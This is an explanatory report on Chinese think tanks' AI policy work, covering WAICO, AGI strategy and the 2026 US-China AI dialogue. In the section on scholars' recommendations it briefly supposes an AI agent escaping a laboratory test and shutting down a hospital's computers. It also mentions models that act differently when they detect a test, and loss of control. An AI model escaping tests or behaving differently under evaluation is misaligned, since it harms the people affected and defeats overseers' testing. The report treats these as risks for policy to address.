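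In September 2022 Wang stepped down as president "by arrangement from above" and became founding president and chair of the council. Yu Tiejun, a deputy, succeeded him. The change looks like an ordinary retirement, although the annual report does not explain the phrase. Wang had led the institute or its predecessor for 15 years, and he became an emeritus professor that year. Yuan Ming, a longtime deputy, moved to the council at the same time as Wang.

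Removing the report did little to hide it from foreign governments. The website US-China Perception Monitor kept a Chinese copy. *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States* (Engelke and Weinstein, 2023), a memo for policymakers, cited that copy. Testimony to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also drew on the report.

### The conclusions return in English

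About a year later, *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023), a longer account of the same three fields, appeared in English under Wang's name. It is probably a revised version of the withdrawn text, since Wang calls it a "study" and reaches nearly the same conclusion. A Peking University website still carries it, dated 17 January 2023, while China-US Focus dates it to 7 February.

| Subject | Chinese text, January 2022 | English article, 2023 |
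|---|---|---|
| Overall position | China follows in most fields, keeps pace in a few and leads in very few | The same |
| AI technology | The United States leads in chips and algorithms; China is strong in recognizing faces and speech | The same, but open-source work keeps the gap in models and algorithms small |
| AI talent | Percentages for those who stay, leave and return | Most of China's top talent works in the United States; no percentages |
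| Effect of decoupling | Both countries lose, and China probably loses more | A "tremendous impact" on China's information technology industry; no comparison of losses |
| Outlook | China is a long way from surpassing the United States in all areas | China will find this "very difficult" |

In the English article, Wang criticizes the Chinese government, writing that poor coordination between its agencies has led to conflicting Chinese positions in international talks on AI. He also attributes America's advantage in talent to its open education and research systems and to immigration. But he leaves out the sentence that had made headlines. The article may have avoided withdrawal because of that omission, because it was in English, or because it appeared at a calmer time.

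### How the judgment on AI has held up

The researchers' view of chips still looks right. The Policy Center for the New South (2026), in *The Multiple Frontlines of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry*, puts the United States ahead in advanced semiconductors, AI models and research, although China has steadily narrowed the gap.

The gap in models is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed American models available to the public. In 2022 the researchers wrote that China "lags far behind the US" in AI, mainly because it had begun training specialists so late. That would be wrong as a description of today's models. Wang's 2023 claim that the gaps are limited and "no generational ones" exist has held up much better. His explanation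 has too, since open-source work lets developers in one country build on what those in another have released.

The talent figures also turned out to be a poor guide to what Chinese companies could build. Even if most of the country's best graduates in the field left, enough capable researchers stayed or returned to train models close to the best in the world.

A small gap in models does not show who has lost more from decoupling. With unlimited access to American chips, Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead, in which case the restrictions held them back a great deal. The comparison also leaves out American companies' unreleased models and their lost sales in China. It does show that China's losses in AI were not crippling. *Tech Edge*, an American report on technology policy, notes that China made progress in AI in 2025 despite its limited supply of chips.

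Aerospace has changed less. The researchers warned in 2022 that China depended on the West for airliners and their core parts, and according to *Tech Edge*, China still can't produce a certified jet engine. Software spreads through published code and papers, but making jet engines requires special materials, manufacturing experience and years of safety testing. Decoupling can therefore do lasting damage in one industry and much less in another, so a single judgment about "technology" is misleading.

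### Where Peking University's scholars work on AI now

Scholars in several parts of the university write about AI policy. Qi Haotian of the School of International Studies became a special researcher at Wang's institute in late 2022. His essay on military AI, which is some of Peking University's most detailed recent work on the subject, appeared in Xiao and colleagues' collection, published by a Tsinghua center. Gregory Gordon, the critic of autonomous weapons, is at the School of Transnational Law.

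The Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding also does this work. Its executive director, Wang Dong, has co-written an article on AI for China-US Focus. Wang Jisi's institute draws on scholars from elsewhere too, including Zhao Minghao, a Fudan professor who is one of its senior research fellows. The institute's website republished Zhao (2024), *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens*, which approaches technology through geopolitics.

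These scholars mostly treat AI as part of a larger subject, such as war or great-power rivalry, while I-AIIG at Tsinghua focuses on the rules for governing AI. This is partly because the scholars specialize in international relations and so tend to ask how a technology changes the balance of power between states.

### AI in the university's talks with Americans

The institute's regular American partner is CSIS. In 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, the two held four video meetings on US-China relations. Scott Kennedy of CSIS came to China at the institute's invitation in September 2022. The institute says he was the first expert from an American think tank to visit the mainland since early 2020. Kennedy later said that people in Washington had found Wang's own visit "like a glass of cool water in a desert" (CSIS's *A Washingtonian in Beijing*). The exchanges grew into a wider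 program for scholars, and CSIS (2024) credited the institute as its partner in that program.

The institute has also worked with Johns Hopkins University on a proposal for an Asia-Pacific community. Each year it invites former foreign ministers and other senior figures to a conference called the Beige Dialogue, named after the campus building where the institute has its offices. The conference's main themes in 2021 were the pandemic, the Asia-Pacific, climate change and Eurasia.

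In 2021 and 2022, AI therefore came up mainly as part of technological competition, and mostly at the institute's seminars for Chinese experts. By then, CISS and Brookings had held several rounds of dialogue on autonomous weapons alone. A general dialogue is less likely to produce a definition or a safety measure, but can address problems that a specialized one takes as given, such as whether scholars can get visas and meet at all. Restoring those contacts was also one of the 2022 text's recommendations.

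### Is the later work as frank?

Peking University scholars continued to criticize Chinese policy after the withdrawal. According to Engelke and Weinstein, the economist Yao Yang argued in January 2023 that China had reacted too strongly to American decoupling and overemphasized technological autonomy. That was a more direct challenge to the government than the reported findings of the 2022 text, which described China's weaknesses but did not blame official strategy for them.

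The language on decoupling itself became more balanced. In *Decoupling*, a report for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Zha Daojiong, a professor at the School of International Studies, writes that both countries could suffer losses and that they can still reverse the trend. He was writing for readers in several countries and proposing steps for both governments, so he had good reason not to say which country would lose more.

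In a 2026 essay, Qi writes frankly about the rivalry in military AI but says little about China's own programs. The 2022 researchers, by contrast, compared the two countries field by field and said where China was behind. Their subjects explain part of the difference, since patents and citations are public, unlike weapons programs.

Wang has remained blunt about diplomacy. In a 2025 talk published as *Between Trust and Tension*, he said that many younger Chinese had not come to terms with "just how badly" relations with the United States had evolved.

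Scholars would probably find it harder now than in 2022 to say in Chinese that China has more to lose from technological decoupling, because they would be directly contradicting Xi Jinping. According to *US-China Technology Competition and the Drive to Shape the Future*, Xi said at a national economic conference in December 2025 that experience had proved that other countries "cannot choke us".

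## Fudan's AI governance center and the Shanghai think tanks

Fudan University in Shanghai opened the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) on 26 July 2025, during the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference (WAIC). The center was set up specifically for AI governance, whereas Peking University's scholars mostly came to AI through their work on great-power rivalry. The center's launch coincided with the start of a national diplomatic campaign. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation the same day.

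The Shanghai city government supported the center's creation, though CGAIG doesn't say how much money or staff it provided. Shanghai hosts the conference every July and is now the headquarters of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed. The Fudan Development Institute says the center's main aim is to build a platform connecting Shanghai, China and the rest of the world. The center gives the city its own experts on a subject for which it wants to be known, and gives the central government a university partner for its diplomacy.

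### People and research

The center's secretariat is at the Fudan Development Institute, the university's think tank, so the center could draw on existing staff and foreign contacts. Its leading figures are Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan; Cai Cuihong, who studies cyberspace and relations between China and the United States; and Yao Xu and Jiang Tianjiao of the Fudan Development Institute. Nicholas Dirks, who heads the New York Academy of Sciences, co-chairs the center's international advisory board, according to CGAIG's *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026).

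CGAIG lists four lines of research:

- rules and institutions for governing AI worldwide
- the technical foundations of AI and digital tools for governance
- capacity-building and global public goods
- setting the global agenda on AI, and international communication

The fourth is unusual, because it makes promoting ideas abroad part of the research program.

UN officials came to see Fudan's work almost immediately. On 27 July 2025 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital technology, visited the center and spoke to foreign students taking part in a youth competition on AI and peace. CGAIG's account of the launch also includes a visit by Armida Alisjahbana, who leads the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, but she went to a different institution, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, to see tools for weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. The visits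 gave the new center some prestige but did not commit the UN to working with it.

### Publications and training

In September 2025 the center published a report on new trends in global AI governance. It starts from the Shanghai Declaration, a statement of principles that China issued at the 2024 conference, and draws on interviews with experts from companies, universities and research institutes in more than ten countries.

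In the interview *China's Role in Global AI Governance*, Jiang (2025) names three obstacles to governing AI together: a widening gap between rich and poor countries, governance split among many bodies, and disagreement between countries about which risks matter. Jiang wants the UN to act as a hub that brings together the results of separate initiatives. Jiang says developing countries want fair access to advanced technology but fear that depending on others for it will leave them without a voice.

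Jiang lists WAICO among China's contributions to this effort and also says the UN must keep its central role. Those positions are compatible only if WAICO passes its work on to the UN. If WAICO sets its own standards for its members, it will add to the fragmentation that Jiang wants to reduce.

Fudan also released a Global AI Governance Index at the 2026 conference. Wu (2026), in *World AI Conference*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, writes that it evaluates international governance from the perspective of developing countries. I-AIIG presented a rival index at the same conference. Fudan's is harder to define because Indonesia, Cuba and Tanzania may want quite different things from AI. Scholars in Shanghai have to decide what counts as the developing world's view, and their choice will affect the results.

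The university also launched a program for visiting scholars from developing countries. CGAIG's other programs include a workshop on capacity-building, a prize for the use of AI in science, a higher-education project with the Asia-Europe Foundation and the youth competition that Gill addressed. Another teaches young overseas Chinese entrepreneurs about conditions in China, which has little to do with helping developing countries govern AI. CGAIG gives no attendance figures for any of these programs.

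The only large number is the national government's July 2026 promise to give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. That averages 1,000 places a year, or seven to eight a year for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. A few trained officials could help a small ministry a good deal, but a national AI industry needs far more people.

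### What WAICO is

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds the functions of harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

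The first signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, reports that no major Western democracy joined at the July signing. By November there were 38 founding members.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the organization will have only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council will elect its chair at its annual meeting, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present. It should decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

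Magliveras expects these rules to cause some trouble in the early years. If all 38 signatories become full members, 26 must attend, so 13 absences would stop the Council from acting. But if exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters, providing training and perhaps providing much of the funding.

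Little is known about WAICO's funding. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reported after the signing that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organization running, Xinhua reported.

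Setting technical standards may be the WAICO function with the most lasting effects. China's labeling rules, for example, require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible notice and hidden data that software can read. If WAICO's members adopted the Chinese format for that data, their regulators would get a working system without designing one, and platforms could recognize each other's labels. Chinese companies would already comply, while foreign competitors would have to adapt their products.

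### What Shanghai scholars did for it

Fudan's center is very unlikely to have produced the proposal for WAICO, because the center and the proposal appeared on the same day. Individual Fudan scholars could have advised officials beforehand, but there is no public record of this. The center's visible contribution came later and is mostly publicity and explanation.

Some of that publicity is official news. CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) passes on a report from Xinhua, the state news agency, a month before the signing. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes the eight later signatures without comment from any scholar. The center also republished Dirks's remark to state television that China's progress was "deeply encouraging".

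The research is harder to separate from diplomacy than it would be at an older institute. Chen told CGTN that Fudan's new reports would "showcase the perspective and stands of China and the Global South". This assumes that the two share a perspective, which a foreign ministry would like other countries to believe. A researcher would first have to ask developing countries whether they do, and the September report's interviews abroad were a step toward that.

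WAICO gives Shanghai's scholars practical questions to work on, because its members need rules of procedure for the Council, a first work program and a way to divide tasks with the UN. Fudan's research on institutions and capacity-building fits those needs well. If the center's scholars helped write such documents, their influence would be much easier to trace than it is now.

### The other Shanghai institutions

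The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies concentrates on foreign policy, while the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences has researchers in economics, law and sociology as well as international relations. Both report to the city government, so neither depends on Fudan for access to officials.

Lu Chuanying is the main specialist on AI and security at Tongji University, which is better known for engineering and architecture. Lu is a vice dean of its School of Political Science and International Relations and a vice president of a Shanghai association on AI and social development, and previously worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. This career is typical of Shanghai, where the few specialists on the subject know one another and often work on the same projects.

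### Lu Chuanying's two routes to AGI

Lu's essay in the June 2026 CISS collection compares how China and the United States are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It begins with a dispute among technologists. One camp thinks AGI requires a new understanding of intelligence itself, and the other thinks engineers can approach it with more data, more computing power and larger models. Lu argues that both camps treat AGI as something that technology and business will produce, with the state only helping or regulating.

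Lu considers that a mistake because nobody knows which technical route will work, when it will succeed or what it will do to society. Companies left to themselves may put all their money into one route and be unable to switch. They also cannot handle the social risks and political pressures that follow. Lu therefore thinks the state should make it possible to keep exploring several routes for a long time, at a cost and risk that society will accept, rather than pick one. In the essay, which Xiao and colleagues published, Lu says the two countries have answered this problem differently.

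| | American "model-centric" path | Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure" path |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | The ultimate goal of innovation | A basic capability to build into the economy and public services |
| Where resources go | Ever stronger models and very large data centers | Computing networks, data systems and practical uses |
| What the state does | Plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies build the models | Coordinates departments, opens up places to use AI and leaves room for several technical routes |
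| Strengths | Fast breakthroughs and influence over global standards | Stability and control |
| Weaknesses | Dependence on one route, concentrated computing power and data, little room to change course | High coordination costs and breakthroughs at unpredictable times |

For the American path, Lu cites a series of government plans from 2016 to the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which applies frontier models to scientific research. For the Chinese path, Lu starts with the 2017 national AI plan and ends with a January 2026 program for AI in manufacturing. Lu notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu calls both paths rational choices under uncertainty and ranks neither above the other.

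This comparison is weak because Lu relies on government documents, while companies build the models. Chinese companies want AGI too. Graylin, writing with colleagues and drawing on conversations at the 2026 conference, reports that DeepSeek is working on multimodal models because it believes AGI requires them. Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. They would have little reason to do this if they were content to spread existing AI abilities through the economy.

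A shortage of chips may explain much of what Lu presents as strategy. A country that cannot buy enough of the best chips has to get more out of weaker ones, and practical uses look more attractive when it cannot carry out the largest training runs. Lu says that each country's circumstances limit its choices, but never mentions that American export controls are one of those circumstances for China. If Chinese companies had unlimited access to chips and immediately built much larger models, the infrastructure path would look like a way of coping with the shortage.

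China's market is also concentrating, which weakens the claim that its path leaves room for many technical routes. Graylin saw far fewer models on display in 2026 than a year earlier, when there were more than 100. Lu's account of the American side is also weak where it treats the 2016 White House report as the start of groundwork for AGI, because that report judged that general AI was at least decades away.

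Lu's account of attitudes is better supported. Graylin found that Chinese developers define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. American officials who assume that every Chinese lab is racing toward a single decisive breakthrough could therefore misread what those labs are doing.

### Wider access or support for Chinese diplomacy?

Supporters of the Shanghai institutions' work say it helps countries the AI boom has left behind, and there is demand for that help. John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, told China Economic Net in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) that developing countries may first need digital infrastructure, then capable regulators, and then skills. Countries without the means to write their own rules can borrow existing ones. Besides the training places, China has promised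 AI cooperation centers with the African Union, the Arab League and other regional groups, and the use of its weather-warning system in 30 countries.

Critics see WAICO as an attempt to gather support for Chinese positions before the UN agrees on anything binding. Xi Jinping called it a major move to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, praise that is valuable to Beijing whether or not WAICO trains anyone.

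Blablová and other European analysts differ in emphasis in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*. One considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europe against dismissing it. Another thinks observers focus too much on standards and overlook the offer of development and training. Graylin suggests that the critics are right about China's intentions and the supporters are right about what WAICO will do, and therefore recommends that Western countries take part as observers instead of boycotting it.

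That seems the most sensible reading of WAICO. An official who learns to test an AI system in Shanghai has gained a useful skill, whatever China's motive for paying. The reading fits Fudan's center less well, because the center has so far shown much more evidence of communication than of training. It could provide more evidence of training by publishing how many people it trains, what they study and whether they learn about European and American rules alongside Chinese ones. It could also publish the method behind its index, so that readers can check whether the method allows China to score badly.

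Developing countries lack computing power most of all, and China has less of that to offer than open-weight models because its own companies are short of advanced chips. But Graylin cites reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. If it does, Jiang's warning about technological dependence will apply to China as well, and Fudan's scholars will have to decide whether to say so in public.

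## How the institutes analysed the 2026 talks between China and the United States

In May 2026, scholars at CISS and Fudan were writing advice ahead of President Trump's visit to Beijing, as officials on both sides considered the first government talks on AI in two years. By December the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a way to warn each other of AI incidents, so the scholars' advice can be compared with what the officials took up.

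### From Geneva to Busan

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese scholars describe the talks in general terms. Sun Chenghao of CISS, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that the delegations discussed AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), an article by four members of Fudan University's CGAIG, gives much the same account.

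According to an American account, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the meeting achieved little because the delegations had prepared for different discussions. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips.

Neither Chinese account of the Geneva talks mentions chips. The two sides' complaints at the time partly support Singer, although the American complaints went beyond technical risks to include Chinese misuse of AI.

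The CGAIG team writes that a second round was due but did not take place after Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and named AI as a promising area for cooperation. Sun took this as a sign that Washington sees a need to engage with China on AI whichever party is in power. That was a lot to infer from a general statement, and almost eleven months passed before officials held another round.

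### The Beijing summit and a late start

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not list any topics.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups and could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Before the summit, the Wall Street Journal had reported a longer list of risks, which the CGAIG team adopted. It covered advanced models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unexpectedly, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models.

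The talks began about two months later than Bessent had predicted. ifeng reported that on 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a round would take place in mid-September, and the spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that a first AI dialogue had already taken place during the latest trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was probably the round reporters had been expecting.

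The CGAIG team had foreseen the connection with trade. In May it wrote, citing Reuters, that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, whereas diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva meeting. The team saw this as an advantage because the trade negotiators met often and had a stable channel. It also expected the talks to lean toward trade and cover export controls.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first firm commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no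 major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list kept "AI". Specialists normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person, while the Trump administration uses it for the technology in general. This difference could cause confusion in a discussion about losing control of advanced systems.

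On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had changed its position on AI governance. China had long favored a broad, multilateral approach, while the new arrangement was bilateral and limited to safety and warnings, which looked like the American approach. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the spokesperson replied that the UN should remain the main channel. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that the spokesperson also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. Beijing was therefore following both approaches, and it did not say how they fit together.

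### Shenzhen in November

At a New York dinner on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to use the next summit to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner and called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

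Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

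Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting does not mention military AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is close to wording China has used since 2023, and applies to all AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it uses that phrase for the whole relationship, not only for nuclear deterrence.

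Bessent also left the scope unclear, speaking first of "any" military decision and then of "major" operations. A rule covering only major operations would permit almost everything that worries critics of autonomous weapons, because a commander could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The main evidence for the understanding is a television interview, whereas the nuclear statement of November 2024 appeared in an official American record of the meeting.

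It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention a separate session, although officials may have treated the summit itself as the November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

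### What the scholars recommended

Xiao Qian of CISS made the most modest proposals. Writing on 12 May, she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". She suggested technical exchanges on testing, exercises in which both sides work through the same scenarios, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents.

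Xiao's main reason is that governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at a Chinese laboratory and shuts down the computers of an American hospital. American officials would see what looked like an attack from Chinese servers. A quick message admitting the error might prevent retaliation, if the laboratory knew what had happened and told its government. Xiao also worries that advanced AI could give small groups biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory.

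Sun's agenda was much wider. It included his plan to extend the 2024 nuclear statement and set red lines, and he thought Trump might be receptive to this because he wanted to be seen as a peace president. Outside military matters, Sun suggested talks on job losses, responsibility for harm caused by AI, and the use of AI for weather warnings, disease forecasting and peacekeeping. He hoped a focus on common risks would lead the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

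Sun warns both governments against rushing into substantive military dialogue, since nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness and promises about them are hard to verify. This is in some tension with the red lines he wants, which would require officials to discuss how AI might enter each step of a nuclear decision. He partly resolves the tension by leaving the early work to Track 2 talks among scholars and retired officers, which is work that CISS also does.

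Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's CGAIG, was more concerned with the terms of the talks. She argued on 14 May that each country may make itself less secure by seeking security through a technological lead, and she set three conditions for cooperation:

- **Reciprocity:** both sides share incident reports, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes, and China does not submit to review or compliance rules that the United States has written alone.
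- **Bounded scope:** talks deal with high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. Security must not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
- **Openness:** the two powers do not turn AI governance into a closed club, and developing countries take part.

Cai's condition of openness conflicts with the view of CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, which argued on 13 May that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world toward an effective framework. Sun takes a position between these views. He says that no framework can work without both countries but denies that he wants them to run things as a "G2".

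Qi Haotian of Peking University asked for more than Xiao did. He proposed a no-first-use promise and a standard message about military AI accidents, both of which concern the armed forces. Xiao's exchanges would leave both countries' weapons and plans unchanged.

### What reached the agenda

| Proposal | Who made it | What the governments had said by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Xiao, Cai; Qi for military accidents | Agreed in September |
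| Exchanges on testing | Xiao, Cai | Bessent expected them; China's September list does not mention them |
| Scenario exercises and shared terms | Xiao | No announcement |
| Human control beyond nuclear weapons | Sun, for other strategic weapons | Bessent reports agreement on major military action; the Chinese account has only a general phrase |
| Red lines for AI in nuclear command | Sun, Cai | No announcement |
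| A nuclear commitment by more countries | Sun | No announcement |
| Mutual no-first-use promise | Qi | No announcement |
| Cooperation on jobs, climate and health | Sun | The dialogue covers "benefits", with no details |
| No security limits on ordinary cloud services | Cai | The United States tightened limits on renting advanced chips abroad |
| A role for developing countries | Cai | None in the bilateral talks; China points to the UN |

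Officials took up the least demanding proposals first. An incident channel does not require either country to slow its research, reveal a weapon or change a law. This order fits Xiao's judgment about what was realistic, but it is weak evidence that her advice mattered. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May, six days before her article, that both governments were already considering official talks. Reuters' sources in the Trump administration also said the president's team wanted a channel to avoid accidental conflict. The CGAIG team itself cited a Brookings analysis that recommended incident notices.

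The channel still lacks details it would need to be useful. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff it, how serious an incident must be before one side alerts the other, or what happens after an alert. The two sides could not rely on their glossaries to decide which incidents to report, because the glossaries differ on loss of control. It is also unclear whether a malfunctioning military drone belongs in the AI channel or in the planned military one. Xiao's case of an accident that looks like an attack could easily end up covered by neither.

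American specialists had similarly limited hopes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion at Brookings in which Brookings fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing". Governments would start with a few incidents, perhaps using only public information, and add more later. Sheehan, of Carnegie, wanted technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they detect a test. He did not think the exchanges required binding limits on either side.

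James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same meeting that arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Sun's red lines are much closer to arms control than Xiao's exchanges are, which may be one reason the red lines have made less progress.

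### How the Fudan team reads Washington

The CGAIG team sorted American opinion into three camps to try to explain what China could expect. The first camp wants to combine talks with pressure. The team places the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, in this camp, and cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who accepts that safety talks can help relations but would tighten export controls at the same time. The team also includes the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which thinks past technology talks with China involved a lot of process and achieved little of substance.

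The second camp wants to manage the worst risks and argues that both countries have a practical interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, even if they do not trust each other. The third takes a longer view and sees the current quiet as a chance for each country to build its strength. As support, the team cites a CSIS survey in which 57 percent of American experts said relations had not truly stabilized.

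The third camp is the weak part of this scheme. It describes the relationship without implying any particular policy on AI talks, so someone could belong to it and to either of the other camps. Singer also does not fit into a single camp, since he wants serious talks on extreme risks, like the second, but would keep the chip controls, like the first. The scheme may therefore lead Chinese readers to assume that Americans who want safety talks will also be flexible on chips.

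The team names several obstacles to carrying out an agreement, including political divisions in the United States, a hard line on China and disputes among American agencies. It names none on the Chinese side, although China's many competing ministries and secretive military could also delay an incident report. The team also read too much into the list of executives traveling with Trump in May. It took the absence of Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as an indirect sign that chip controls would remain difficult. Huang did attend the summit, according to The Straits Times, though the prediction about chips was right.

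### Chips for safety

Some people have imagined the United States easing its controls on advanced chips in exchange for stricter AI safety measures in China. Singer argues that Washington should reject this bargain in 2026, as it did in 2024. He reasons that if a model built in either country could help someone cause a catastrophe anywhere, China should want to test its models for its own sake. More chips would also help Chinese companies train stronger models, which could increase the risks that the safety measures were meant to reduce, though Singer doesn't make this argument.

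Singer thinks China now has more to contribute than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Singer suggests that the two sides compare methods for "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold its techniques for extracting sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that could help an attacker. This is close to the exchange that Xiao and Cai want, and it would help meet Cai's condition of reciprocity, because both sides would have results to offer.

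These Chinese scholars argue that the chip controls make safety cooperation harder, though none of them openly asks for chips in return for cooperating on safety. Xiao writes that if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation becomes "politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary". Cai makes the more practical objection that a Chinese official who shares safety test results has to consider whether Washington will use them to justify the next restriction.

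That fear is reasonable, because recent American statements would give a Chinese negotiator good reason to be careful about what to disclose. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July, former American officials recommended the talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent has also said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

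The nearest thing to an official reply came on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains. A Chinese spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed, exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. The same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese customers can rent. Cai had warned in May against limiting cloud services in this way.

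Xi met Trump three days later anyway and called for more communication on AI safety. This supports Singer's view that the two countries can discuss safety without a deal on chips. But so far China has had to give up very little. It would find it harder to share the results of dangerous-capability tests, because they could expose weaknesses in Chinese models while the chip controls remained in force.

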